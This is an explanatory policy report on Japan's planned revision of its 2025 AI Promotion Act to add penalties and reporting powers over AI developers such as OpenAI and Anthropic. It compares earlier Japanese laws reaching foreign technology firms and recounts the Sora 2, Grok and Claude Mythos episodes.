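# Japan's AI law revision and its reach over US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic

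## Background: Japan's AI law of 2025 and its dependence on American models

Japan has had a general law on artificial intelligence since 2025. It promotes the technology and contains no penalties. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties, require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and give the state stronger powers over those providers. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the drafters apparently had in mind OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The government wants to settle the text soon and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament. As of early December 2026 it has not done so, and the 2025 law remains unchanged.

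### The AI Promotion Act

That law is the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025). The Cabinet Office (内閣府) justified it in *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) by saying that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many Japanese are uneasy about the technology. Article 1 states an economic purpose, which is to promote AI research and use systematically for the good of citizens and the national economy. Most of the 28 articles therefore assign tasks to public bodies. The state is to support research, open up computing facilities and data, train specialists and draw up a basic plan, under a strategic headquarters chaired by the Prime Minister and including every minister.

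According to *日本の AI 法制*, a commentary on the law by One Asia Lawyers (2026), only Article 7 in substance addresses companies. It covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or who uses AI in business, so it applies to an office that drafts its letters with a chatbot as well as to the company that trained the model. These businesses are to endeavour to become more efficient and create new industries through AI. They also "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government", in the official English text on Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The second duty is worded more strictly, but neither carries a penalty.

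Article 13 requires the state to issue guidelines that follow international norms, and the strategic headquarters adopted them on 19 December 2025. Under these non-binding guidelines, developers and businesses should manage risk across a system's whole life, tell users about its limits, guard against criminal misuse, plan for breakdowns and deal fairly with data owners.

Article 16 matters most for the events of 2026. It requires the state to gather information on AI trends at home and abroad and to analyse cases in which wrongful or improper use of AI has infringed citizens' rights. On that basis, the state must give guidance and advice to developers and businesses or take "other necessary measures". The article does not require companies to answer the state's questions. Officials can only point to the general duty to cooperate in Article 7, and a company that disregards that duty may receive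 further guidance. One Asia Lawyers mentions press reports that the government was considering publishing the names of companies in some cases, which could hurt a firm's reputation.

The Act has no clause on whether it applies abroad, but the responsible minister told the lower house on 8 April 2025 that it applies to foreign businesses that target companies or citizens in Japan, for instance by developing AI in Japanese. A note in the December guidelines also includes foreign businesses. An American developer with Japanese customers therefore has the same duty to cooperate as a Japanese developer, and neither faces a penalty for failing to do so.

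Article 2 of the law's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. This clause is the basis for the current revision.

### From request to order

Japanese authorities can get a company to act in several ways, and the dispute over the revision is largely about which of these the state should be able to use on AI developers. If criminals used an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, officials in Tokyo might want to know how the criminals got past the model's safeguards.

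Under the present law, officials can write to the developer to request information. This is administrative guidance, which has no legal force, so the developer may answer fully, answer in part or ignore the request. A statute could instead entitle officials to a compulsory report (*hōkoku chōshū*), and a refusal or a false reply would then be punishable.

If the reply shows that the safeguards were poor, the authority usually issues a recommendation, which is a formal request to repair them. If the developer does nothing, the authority can issue a binding order. The law punishes the developer for disobeying that order, but not for the poor safeguards alone.

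A seven-member working group in the Cabinet Office has been discussing the revision since 28 October 2026. In its summary draft of 18 November, the group proposes indirect penalties, which would apply only when a business fails to comply with a demand for a report or an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The draft also records that some unnamed businesses declined to cooperate with investigations under Article 16.

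### The binding draft of 2024 and the softer law that followed

The idea of compulsion predates the Act. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田 et al., February 2024) sketched a "basic law for the promotion of responsible AI". Five volunteers from a working group of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wrote it: four lawyers, including Tonomura (殿村) and Okada (岡田), and Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University.

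Their plan concerned only frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The state would designate them by the scale and purpose of their models. Seven duties would follow, which the authors took largely from the voluntary commitments of American AI companies:

- safety tests by inside and outside teams in high-risk fields
- exchange of information about risks with other companies and the government
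- protection of unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- ways for outsiders to find and report flaws
- notice to users that they are dealing with generative AI
- publication of what a model can and cannot do
- research on risks to society

The statute would state these duties in general terms and leave companies or industry bodies to write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a third party such as the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), the public body that evaluates the safety of AI models. After a breach or an incident, officials could demand reports and inspect premises. Surcharges or criminal penalties would back these requirements, but the proposal leaves the amounts for later. It also leaves open the law's geographic reach, including whether it should cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

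殿村 and colleagues described two scenarios to explain why the big developers' voluntary promises might not be enough. In the first, a company from a country outside the international AI agreements offers its model in Japan, and the government cannot begin to assess the risk because it knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the second, a large American company voluntarily shares some information with Tokyo in normal times, but when something goes wrong, it attends first to the American and European authorities that can compel it. Japan then learns less, and learns it later, while the damage may be spreading. They raised this as a concern without citing an actual case, but it closely matches the position that the 2026 revision is meant to get Japan out of.

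The party did not adopt the plan in this form. The LDP AI project team's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), issued in April, started from voluntary action and soft law (guidelines without legal force) and allowed only the minimum necessary binding law. The February draft had presented Japan as the one major player without binding rules, citing a planned American reporting duty for powerful models as one of its main examples. The case for binding rules weakened in January 2025, when the United States withdrew the executive order on which that duty rested.

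Two advisory panels, the AI Strategy Council and the study group under it, then supplied the reasoning for the law that Japan passed. They published their interim report, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. The panels granted that penalties give an authority real force and make rules more effective, but they saw a danger of holding back a young field. They also noted that a rule restricting people's rights has to be precise, which makes it slow to draft and hard to adjust when the technology changes. Guidelines can be changed quickly but depend on voluntary compliance. The panels saw a middle way in a statute that sets out the duties of businesses without punishing breaches. They expected such duties to exert some discipline on both foreign and domestic companies merely by being written into law.

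The panels also feared that a new rule would deter Japanese companies, which are known for careful compliance, from research and services that it did not forbid. They therefore argued that statutory regulation should cover only what companies could not be expected to do by themselves. In their view, the law already covered much of the rest. They matched the known risks of AI with existing statutes, from the criminal code's provisions on computer viruses to copyright law, and the only risk without one was that people might lose control of an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do all kinds of tasks as well as a human.

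The public seems to have been more worried. In a 17-country survey that the panels cited, 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. The consultation on the draft report drew 4,557 comments. Most came from individuals, but AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) also counts 38 organisations, about a quarter of them foreign companies or their Japanese subsidiaries. Google, Microsoft's Japanese company and Meta had already spoken at the study group's hearings.

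The argument from compliance is based on Japanese firms, so it is weakest for the foreign companies that the revision now targets. The interim report noted that foreign businesses supply much of the generative AI used in Japan and that distance can make their cooperation hard to obtain. The panels recommended considering a rule that expressly covered foreign businesses, partly so that domestic competitors would not carry the burden alone, but the Act included no such rule. The panels also knew that AI could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they left those dangers to the security ministries for further study.

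Okada, Ikegai and Tonomura, who argued for binding rules in 2024, are now members of the working group that is preparing the revision. Okada sat on the AI Strategy Council when it endorsed the lighter approach, and Ikegai and Tonomura sat on the study group.

The 2025 AI law passed less than four months after the interim report, and the revision still has to go through the same steps. The Cabinet must approve a government bill before it goes to the Diet. A committee of one house then examines it, the full house votes, and the other house repeats the process. In 2025 the Cabinet approved the AI bill and submitted it on 28 February. The lower house questioned the minister in April, the upper house committee dealt with the bill on 27 May, and the Diet passed it the next day. The law was promulgated on 4 June, and its last parts came into force on 1 September.

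Diet committees often attach non-binding resolutions to a bill to express their wishes to the government. One Asia Lawyers point to two attached to the AI bill. The lower house committee asked officials who investigate or advise businesses to avoid burdening them excessively and to respect trade secrets. It also asked the government to consider risk-based regulation if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The upper house committee adopted similar texts. The Diet had therefore contemplated something like the present revision before the Act became law.

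### Dependence on foreign models

The interim report said that foreign businesses supply much of Japan's generative AI, but it gave no market shares for ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini that would show how much the country relies on the companies it now wants to regulate. Its figures cover generative AI use in general, which was low. According to the 2024 government white paper it cited, 9.1% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Among companies, 46.8% used it at work, compared with 84.7% in the United States.

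Those numbers are old, and use has grown since. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026), which the Cabinet adopted on 14 July, reports that AI use has grown rapidly in large enterprises and research institutions, but that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in both use and private investment. The government wants almost all citizens to use AI routinely. Unless Japanese models take a larger share, achieving that aim would make the country more dependent on foreign suppliers.

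Japan has its own developers, including NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, which all gave their views to the working group in November 2026. But Watanabe (2025), in *AIの現状と課題*, judged that Japan struggles to compete on scale in general-purpose models. His slides attribute the lag in development to too little investment, too few specialists, a shortage of training data, the language and Japanese caution, among other causes. He saw better chances in small but capable models, AI for particular industries and models adapted to local language and culture. More investment may help somewhat. 津田 and 藤井 (2026), in *AI関連制度整備の世界的潮流*, mention press reports that the economy ministry might invest very large sums in domestic AI.

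The second AI Basic Plan takes much the same position as Watanabe. It bases Japan's strategy on "vertical AI", built for particular industries and public services, and "physical AI", which acts through machines. Under the plan, Japan "must avoid excessive dependence on any particular country or company", so that it can choose and run trustworthy AI whenever it needs to. The plan's term for this goal is "AI Sovereignty", a phrase the LDP had taken up two months earlier in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). The government wants to work with like-minded countries rather than isolate itself. It also wants to strengthen Japan's own computing power and its models in government, defence and critical infrastructure, and to make Japanese semiconductors, equipment and materials so useful to others that they improve its bargaining position.

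The government's own AI service, GENAI, serves 180,000 public employees, and the plan presents it as a way to use AI without relying too heavily on any one operator or underlying model. Being able to switch models makes the service less vulnerable if a single supplier fails or refuses to provide its model, but the replacement would not necessarily be Japanese. In cybersecurity, the field that prompted the revision, the same plan urges organisations to make active use of highly capable frontier AI to find and repair their weaknesses. Japan thus wants more control over the most capable models while telling its own organisations to use them, which would make a threat to shut out a supplier awkward to carry out.

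OpenAI Japan and Anthropic Japan took part in the working group's hearing of 11 November 2026, as did Google. A local company gives officials someone to contact, and the interim report had suggested in 2025 that authorities deal with foreign businesses through a Japanese branch or representative where one exists. But a local company can hand over only the information it holds or can obtain, and questions about how a model was trained or why a safeguard failed have to go to the US developer. The customer's contract also matters because the summary draft, according to 日本時事新聞, places the duties on whoever provides the AI service. If the American parent is the provider and the Japanese company only sells or supports the product, the legal duty falls on the parent.

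## How Japan brought foreign technology companies under its laws before the AI revision

Japanese regulators had trouble regulating American parent companies well before generative AI. Foreign companies provided email, social media and app stores, and many contracted directly with Japanese users. Since 2020 Japan has amended older laws, passed new ones and begun enforcing one it had neglected so that officials could deal with these companies. Each law relies on a nexus, the fact that connects a foreign company to Japan, and on some way to put pressure on a company that does not respond.

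### Telecommunications: a representative in Japan, from 2021

The Telecommunications Business Act covers services that carry other people's messages, from telephone networks to email and chat. It used to have little effect on providers without equipment in Japan. The business federation Keidanren complained in 2019 that, in practice, the Act's rule on the secrecy of communications did not apply to such companies. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *電気通信事業法及び日本電信電話株式会社等に関する法律の一部を改正する法律（令和２年法律第30号）の施行に向けた関係省令等について* cites large leaks of user data and major outages at foreign services, as well as a competitive disadvantage for Japanese providers, which had to obey rules that their foreign rivals could ignore.

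The Diet passed an amendment to the Telecommunications Business Act on 15 May 2020, and it came into force on 1 April 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *Japan's Efforts to Strengthen the Effectiveness of Enforcement Against Foreign Telecommunications Operators*. Under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' reading, the amended Act covers a foreign company that clearly intends to serve people in Japan. Two ministry officials, 小杉 and 渡部 (2021), list three signs of that intention in *外国法人等が電気通信事業を営む場合における電気通信事業法の適用に関する考え方*: the service is in Japanese, customers can pay in yen, or the company advertises in Japan. Any one may be enough, but officials still have to look at each case. A chat service that is offered only in English, takes only dollars and does not advertise in Japan would probably fall outside the Act even if some people in Tokyo used it.

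A company covered by the Act must register with the ministry or notify it. Notification is enough for a provider that has no telecommunications lines of its own in Japan. Either way, a foreign company must name a domestic representative, a person or firm with an address in Japan and the authority to receive the minister's formal decisions on the company's behalf. The company must also file proof of that authority. The ministry hopes the representative will also pass on everyday questions and answers.

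The ministry considered requiring foreign providers to open an office instead of naming a representative. It rejected the idea in a 2020 assessment, reproduced in its 2024 review, *規制の事後評価書*. An office would have been expensive for companies without one, some of them might have left the Japanese market, and the requirement might have breached international agreements. Naming a representative costs very little by comparison. A company can choose its existing Japanese subsidiary or a lawyer, and the ministry estimated that the paperwork costs 3,062 yen, assuming two employees spend half an hour on the form.

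Apart from having to appoint a representative, foreign companies have much the same duties as Japanese ones. They must protect the secrecy of communications and report serious outages (Articles 4 and 28). The ministry can order them to improve their operations (Article 29), and it can demand reports and carry out inspections (Article 166).

The amendment also added Article 167-2, which allows the minister to publish the names of violators. The company or its representative can normally comment first, except in an emergency. 小杉 and 渡部 explain that a foreign company might keep operating without correcting a breach, so users need to know about it to choose another provider. A company that fails to register when required can also be fined up to 2 million yen, according to DLA Piper (2020), but that fine is of little use against online services that only have to file a notification.

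Most of the large platforms complied with the filing rule. The ministry's *外国法人等に対する法執行の実効性の確保 施行状況について* (2024) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, X, Zoom and Discord among the companies that had filed by the end of June 2024. The Japanese company iTunes filed for Apple because it provides the service to customers in Japan. The 2024 review counted 182 foreign companies among Japan's telecommunications businesses at the end of March 2024.

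According to the same review, no case had called for an improvement order against a foreign provider, so the ministry could not measure how well the amendment protected users. Consumer centres had received many complaints about online game charges and internet shopping, but the ministry found no clear breach of the Act in them.

An advisory committee discussed these results on 9 August 2024. The official in charge said the ministry had not yet published any foreign company's name because the companies that had to file had generally done so. He added that contact with foreign companies had become easier during recent outages and disputes over user data, and that this had led to practical enforcement. In the minutes, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *情報通信審議会 電気通信事業政策部会 通信政策特別委員会（第15回）議事録* (2024), Yōsuke Okada, an economist at Seijo University (not the lawyer Okada of the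 AI working group), says American litigation forces Japanese companies to hand over large amounts of information, while Japanese law has no comparable way to get it from large platforms. He had the impression that domestic representatives mostly acted as a reception desk and had no real authority.

Okada did not cite a particular case. The official did not dispute the general difficulty and replied that Japan was beginning to exchange information with European and British regulators. Okada agreed that this was important, because Japan could not easily stand up to global companies alone. Both accounts can be true, since a representative can make contact easier without making the parent company more willing to share information.

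At the same meeting, Hayashi, a law professor at Nagoya University, asked when the ministry would use its power to publicly name companies. He thought naming a company might not be a traditional sanction, because it doesn't restrict anyone's rights, but said it clearly works by affecting the company's reputation. He wanted the ministry to publish criteria so that companies could predict when they would be named. The official said there were too few cases to write criteria yet.

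### Personal information: compulsory reports and orders, from 2022

Article 171 of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information extends the law to businesses abroad that handle the personal data of people in Japan in connection with supplying goods or services to people there. The law applies even if a business has no office or equipment in Japan, and it sets no minimum number of users.

The Act had covered some foreign businesses since 2017, but its regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, could only advise them or make recommendations. Amendments passed in 2020 removed that limit when they took effect on 1 April 2022. The commission can now require reports from foreign companies under Article 146 and issue binding orders to them under Article 148. It can also announce publicly that a company has disobeyed an order.

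The amendments punish disobeying an order much more heavily than refusing to report. Refusing to report, or filing a false report, can lead to a fine of up to 500,000 yen. If a company disobeys an order, the responsible individual faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen, and the company faces a fine of up to 100 million yen. A company with something serious to hide might therefore find it cheaper to withhold the report than to disobey an order later, although the refusal would attract attention.

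On 2 June 2023, the commission announced that it had cautioned OpenAI about ChatGPT. It told the company not to collect sensitive personal data, such as medical histories, for machine learning without consent, and to explain in Japanese what it uses people's data for. The commission did this through guidance under Article 147, although it had been able to demand reports from foreign companies for more than a year. The case confirms that the commission considered OpenAI within its reach, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to an order.

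### The registration drive of 2022

In the same year, the government began enforcing a duty that many foreign technology companies had long neglected. The Companies Act requires a foreign company that intends to do business continuously in Japan to appoint representatives, at least one of whom must have an address there. The company must then register within three weeks, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Do you remember to register a Foreign Company?*. The older Commercial Code had required an office. Lawmakers dropped that requirement in 2005 as digital trade grew, according to *外国会社とは何か* by 松澤 (2022) of the NLI Research Institute.

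A foreign company has to register in Japan if it does continuous business with customers there, even if it does so entirely over the internet. Baker McKenzie's *Japan* describes a website in Japanese that solicits Japanese customers as a typical case. A company that doesn't try to attract such customers, and merely accepts those who find its ordinary website, is generally thought to be exempt. A foreign parent that itself does continuous business with customers in Japan has to register even if it has a Japanese subsidiary.

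Many companies without a physical presence in Japan had not registered, apparently because nobody pressed them to. Registration brings some unwelcome obligations, such as publishing a balance sheet if the company resembles a Japanese joint-stock company. Baker McKenzie also warned that the representative's wide powers might lead tax officials to decide that the company had a taxable presence in Japan.

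At the end of 2021 the justice and communications ministries wrote to foreign companies that had filed under the telecommunications law. Because of that law, the government had a list of foreign providers and representatives in Japan it could contact, and the communications ministry sent some of its letters about registration through those representatives. On 29 March 2022 the Ministry of Justice followed up with notices telling 48 companies that seemed to be in breach to register or explain why they would not.

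The ministry repeated the request in early June with a deadline of 13 June, and said it would ask the courts to fine companies that still did not intend to register, according to a PYMNTS report citing the Nikkei newspaper. Seven companies did not comply, and the ministry reported them to the Tokyo District Court for breach of their duty, according to early July news coverage that 松澤 cites.

Others moved quickly once court action was likely. Google registered on 7 July and Microsoft on 11 July, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Google, Microsoft registered in Japan as foreign tech firms* (2022). By 23 August, 28 of the 48 companies had registered or applied to do so, and the other 20 had done neither. Meta had registered and Twitter had applied, according to Arab News' *28 foreign IT companies registering in Japan as asked* (2022), which cited the Jiji news agency.

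The fines are so small that they can hardly explain why the largest companies complied. A company's representative in Japan can be fined up to 1 million yen for registering late, and anyone who does business for an unregistered company can be fined an amount equal to the registration tax. Before the campaign, Baker McKenzie knew of no sanctions imposed for failing to register. The more serious threat is that if a company ignores a written warning from the justice minister, the minister can ask a court to bar it from continuing business in Japan or to order the liquidation of its assets there. Press coverage of the companies' delay may also have had some effect.

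Registration mainly helps people who want to sue. Someone defamed on a social network can bring a case against the American operator through its representative in Japan, without sending documents overseas. The registered representative can act for the company in all matters related to its Japanese business, including in court, while the representative under the telecommunications law deals only with telecommunications. Neither appointment requires the parent company to disclose how its products work, so officials need a separate power to demand that information.

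### Large platforms: designation and disclosure, from 2025

The Information Distribution Platform Act gives officials such a power over large social networks and similar services. It revises an older law on the liability of internet providers. Its new duties, which mainly address defamation and other illegal or harmful posts, took effect on 1 April 2025.

The communications minister decides which platforms are large enough and designates them under Article 20, so companies do not have to judge whether the duties apply to them. The first five were Google, Meta, TikTok, X and the Japanese company LY, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Designation of Large-Scale Specified Telecommunications Service Providers* (2025), published on 30 April 2025. A month later the ministry added Pinterest and three Japanese companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan*.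 A foreign company names a representative or agent in Japan when it files its details with the ministry. The ministry reported that all nine companies had filed by the end of August.

The duties concern procedure more than the content of posts. A designated company must provide a way to request deletion and a system for handling the requests. Within seven days, it must tell the person who complained whether it will delete the post. It decides under its own standards, which it must publish. It must also report publicly each year on how it has carried out these duties.

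Following the usual Japanese sequence, the ministry can demand a report under Article 29, then issue a recommendation and then an order under Article 30. A company that disobeys an order can be fined up to 100 million yen.

The first annual disclosures led to a test of these powers in the summer of 2026. All nine companies published their reports by the end of May, but the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications could not find some of the required items and demanded explanations from the companies concerned. Google, X, Meta and the Japanese companies Dwango and Shonan Seibu Home acknowledged gaps but told the ministry that, for technical reasons, they could not correct everything immediately.

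In July the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sent all five recommendations and further demands for reports. It set 31 August as the deadline for the first steps, including improvement plans, and required progress reports in Japanese by 30 October and then every three months until 30 April 2027.

Three American companies answered the ministry's demand for information and admitted omissions, but the ministry was asking about items that the law already required them to publish. An AI developer might be much more reluctant to describe a security flaw or how its safeguards failed. The recommendations alone did not expose the companies to a fine.

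Not all of Japan's new rules for online platforms carry penalties. Election rules that parliament approved on 13 July 2026 require labels on AI-generated images and videos and forbid platforms and users to spread false information about candidates. The authorities cannot punish anyone who breaks them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026), and Japanese media questioned whether the rules would work.

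### Smartphones: a surcharge based on sales, from December 2025

Of these laws, the smartphone competition law could cost companies the most money. The Act on Promotion of Competition for Specified Smartphone Software passed in June 2024 and took full effect on 18 December 2025. It covers mobile operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, and aims to stop the companies that control them from shutting out competitors.

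As under the platform law, a regulator names the companies covered. The Japan Fair Trade Commission can designate providers whose software has at least 40 million monthly users in Japan. In March 2025 it designated Google, Apple and Apple's Japanese subsidiary, iTunes. The commission avoided a dispute over which Apple company was responsible by designating both the American parent and the subsidiary.

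The law bans the designated companies from certain practices that it lists in advance. Apple, for instance, may not block rival app stores on iPhones or force app developers to use its payment system, although it can take measures necessary for security or certain other purposes. The companies must submit regular compliance reports. The commission can demand further information, inspect companies and order them to stop a prohibited practice.

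For some of these breaches, including those concerning app stores and payment, the commission must also impose a surcharge (課徴金), an administrative payment separate from a criminal fine. It is 20% of the relevant sales in Japan during the breach, or 30% for a repeated breach. On sales of 50 billion yen, a first surcharge would be 10 billion yen, which is 100 times the largest corporate fine under the personal information and platform laws.

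Apple changed its rules for Japan when the law took effect, before any surcharge was imposed. In December 2025 it announced that iPhone users there would be able to install other app stores and that developers could offer other ways to pay, though Apple would still charge commissions on many of these sales. Its large sales in Japan gave it good reason to comply, but the amount it would lose by disobeying must have mattered too.

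### Serving documents on a company abroad

All these powers depend on service, the formal delivery of an official document to the company. An order normally takes effect when it reaches the recipient. In its 2020 assessment of the telecommunications amendment, the communications ministry warned that carrying out orders against companies abroad could infringe another country's sovereignty. It therefore required foreign companies to have a representative in Japan. Officials can hand an order to the representative, which counts as delivery to the company and requires no official act abroad.

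Suing a foreign company takes longer if it has no representative in Japan. Under Article 108 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a Japanese court asks the authorities of the other country, or a Japanese ambassador or consul there, to deliver its documents. According to Baker McKenzie, a claimant suing an unregistered foreign company had to obtain a certificate from the company's home country and have the complaint and evidence translated before the documents went abroad. More than six months could pass between filing the case and the start of the trial. If the company is registered, the claimant can send the documents in Japanese to its representative's address.

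Some regulators can use a similar procedure for their own decisions, because the personal information law and the Antimonopoly Act apply Article 108 to documents that the regulator must serve abroad. If that fails, the regulator can serve the document by publication, which means posting a notice that it is available for collection. After six weeks, the law treats the foreign company as having received the document, so the company cannot block an order by ignoring it.

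Service by publication gives Japan no power over a foreign company's property overseas. A business with a subsidiary, customers and income in Japan has more to lose there than one that only runs a website from abroad.

### The levers compared

At the end of 2025, only the smartphone law among these five had a penalty linked to sales. The others relied on fixed fines, publicity or, under the Companies Act, a possible court order stopping a company's business in Japan.

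| Law | Nexus with Japan | Representative in Japan | Naming | Fine | Surcharge | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Business Act, amended from April 2021 | Clear intention to serve people in Japan | Required; receives official decisions | Yes, under Article 167-2 | Up to ¥2 million for failing to register | None | 182 foreign companies on the books by March 2024; no improvement orders against them and no foreign company named by August 2024 |
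| Personal information law, amended from April 2022 | Handling data of people in Japan while supplying goods or services there | Not required | Yes, after breach of an order | Up to ¥100 million for a company that disobeys an order | None at the end of 2025 | Guidance to OpenAI in June 2023 |
| Companies Act, registration drive of 2022 | Continuous business with customers in Japan | Required; can act for the company in court | No specific power | Up to ¥1 million for late registration, payable by the representative | None | 28 of 48 companies registered or applied by August 2022; seven reported to a court |
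| Information Distribution Platform Act, from April 2025 | Designation as a large platform | Required | Ministry named five companies in 2026 | Up to ¥100 million for a company that disobeys an order | None | Nine companies designated; Google, Meta, X and two Japanese companies admitted gaps in their disclosures |
| Smartphone competition law, from December 2025 | Designation; at least 40 million monthly users in Japan | Apple's Japanese company designated alongside its parent | Commission announces designations | Yes, for disobeying an order | 20% of relevant sales in Japan; 30% for a repeated breach | Apple opened iPhones in Japan to other app stores and payment methods |

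## Requests without the power to compel, October 2025 to October 2026

The government first asked an American developer to change an AI product five weeks after the AI Promotion Act came fully into force. Unlike the regulators of personal data or large platforms, the Cabinet Office could not issue a binding order if the company refused. Over the following year it made requests of foreign AI companies, with mixed results, and in October 2026 the government began reviewing the law.

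### OpenAI and the Sora 2 videos

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns a written description into a short video with sound. Social media soon filled with clips of characters from *One Piece*, *Demon Slayer*, Pokémon and Mario, according to The Express Tribune's *Japanese government urges OpenAI to prevent copyright violations in Sora 2*. On 6 October the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to take measures against copyright infringement. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, disclosed the request on 10 October, as Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reported.

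The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said on television that Japan had asked OpenAI to adopt an opt-in model, which would require a character's owner to approve its use first, according to The Japan Times (2025). OpenAI was using an opt-out model, in which users could generate a character unless its owner objected. Under opt-out, a studio has to discover videos of its characters and then write to OpenAI, while the existing clips keep circulating. Taira also wanted a way to pay owners whose characters appeared, and said the government had asked OpenAI to let owners request deletion.

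OpenAI reacted quickly, but at first it kept the opt-out policy that Japan most wanted it to change. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised improvements in a blog post on 4 October, two days before the Cabinet Office made its request. He gave no specifics, and the company kept opt-out for the time being, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2*. By 10 October OpenAI was planning an opt-out system for rights holders, more transparency about training data and stronger content filters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2*. Better filters could keep many characters out of the videos, but owners would still have to object.

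The government could not have ordered OpenAI to do more. According to heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*, Japan had no legal basis for its demand. Copyright owners could sue for infringement themselves. The Decoder reported that the government might invoke Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act if violations continued. That would have given officials a firmer basis for an investigation, but it would probably have led only to guidance. Taira said he hoped OpenAI would comply voluntarily.

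CODA, an association that represents Japanese content companies, sent OpenAI its own written request on 27 October, three weeks after the government's. It had found that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese works, and it concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on them. CODA argued that when a model reproduces specific works, the copying during training may itself infringe copyright. Settling that point would require knowing what was in the training data, and the AI Promotion Act did not give the Cabinet Office the right to find out.

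### X and the Grok images

The next case involved much more serious harm. Users of Elon Musk's social network X could have Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI, alter photographs of real people. Between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, Grok generated and publicly shared about 3 million sexualised images of people who had not consented, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). About 23,000 of the images probably depicted minors.

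Japan had adopted its non-binding AI guidelines only ten days before this began. They encouraged developers to use watermarks, records of where content came from and technical controls to prevent inappropriate output. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) pointed out that they did not even mention publishing the names of companies. The law firm still saw some reason to follow them, because it was unclear how far the state's power to take "other necessary measures" went, and because a company that had followed the guidelines could more easily defend its directors after an incident.

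On 16 January 2026, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements but had not yet received a response, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Officials had also sent X written questions about how it prevented deepfakes and other images that violate people's privacy, intellectual property or control over their likeness, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report.

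Onoda said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that one option was guidance under the AI law. If X ignored the first request, the government's main recourse would therefore be a more formal request.

xAI had in fact already changed Grok by the time Onoda spoke. Two days earlier it said that it had stopped users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they were illegal, but it did not name the places, according to Reuters' *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). It was therefore unclear whether the second restriction applied in Japan. Officials there thought that the changes had not fully contained the risk, Invezz reported.

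Japan's request may have added to the pressure on xAI, but other governments had gone further. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain and Canada were continuing their investigations. xAI therefore had good reason to change Grok even without Japan's request.

The unanswered questions also left officials unable to see how Grok's safeguards worked or how often they failed, since officials could test it only by typing in prompts. This made it hard to judge whether the January changes would last.

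### An investigation that some businesses did not help with

X's silence became public because a minister mentioned it. The working group said more vaguely that some businesses did not cooperate with an investigation under Article 16. 日本時事新聞 noted that the group identified neither the businesses nor the investigation.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because the group's wording could describe either a frontier developer refusing to explain a security failure, which would be a strong argument for compulsion, or a few small firms ignoring a general questionnaire, which would be a weak one. The wording could also fit X, but nothing published connects X to the refusal, and X may have replied after 16 January. There is also no public basis for attributing the refusal to OpenAI or Anthropic, even though the bill's drafters apparently had them in mind.

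The minutes of the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, do not name the speakers. They record the view that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases and not in others. One opinion was that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

### Claude Mythos and the risk of cyberattacks

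Anyone online could see what Sora 2 and Grok were producing. During 2026 the government became more worried that advanced models could help people break into computer systems, a danger that is harder to observe from outside.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos made this concern more prominent. On 19 June, the government released a draft of its second AI Basic Plan, only six months after the Cabinet had adopted the first. The government wrote the draft's warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks with advanced models such as Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026).

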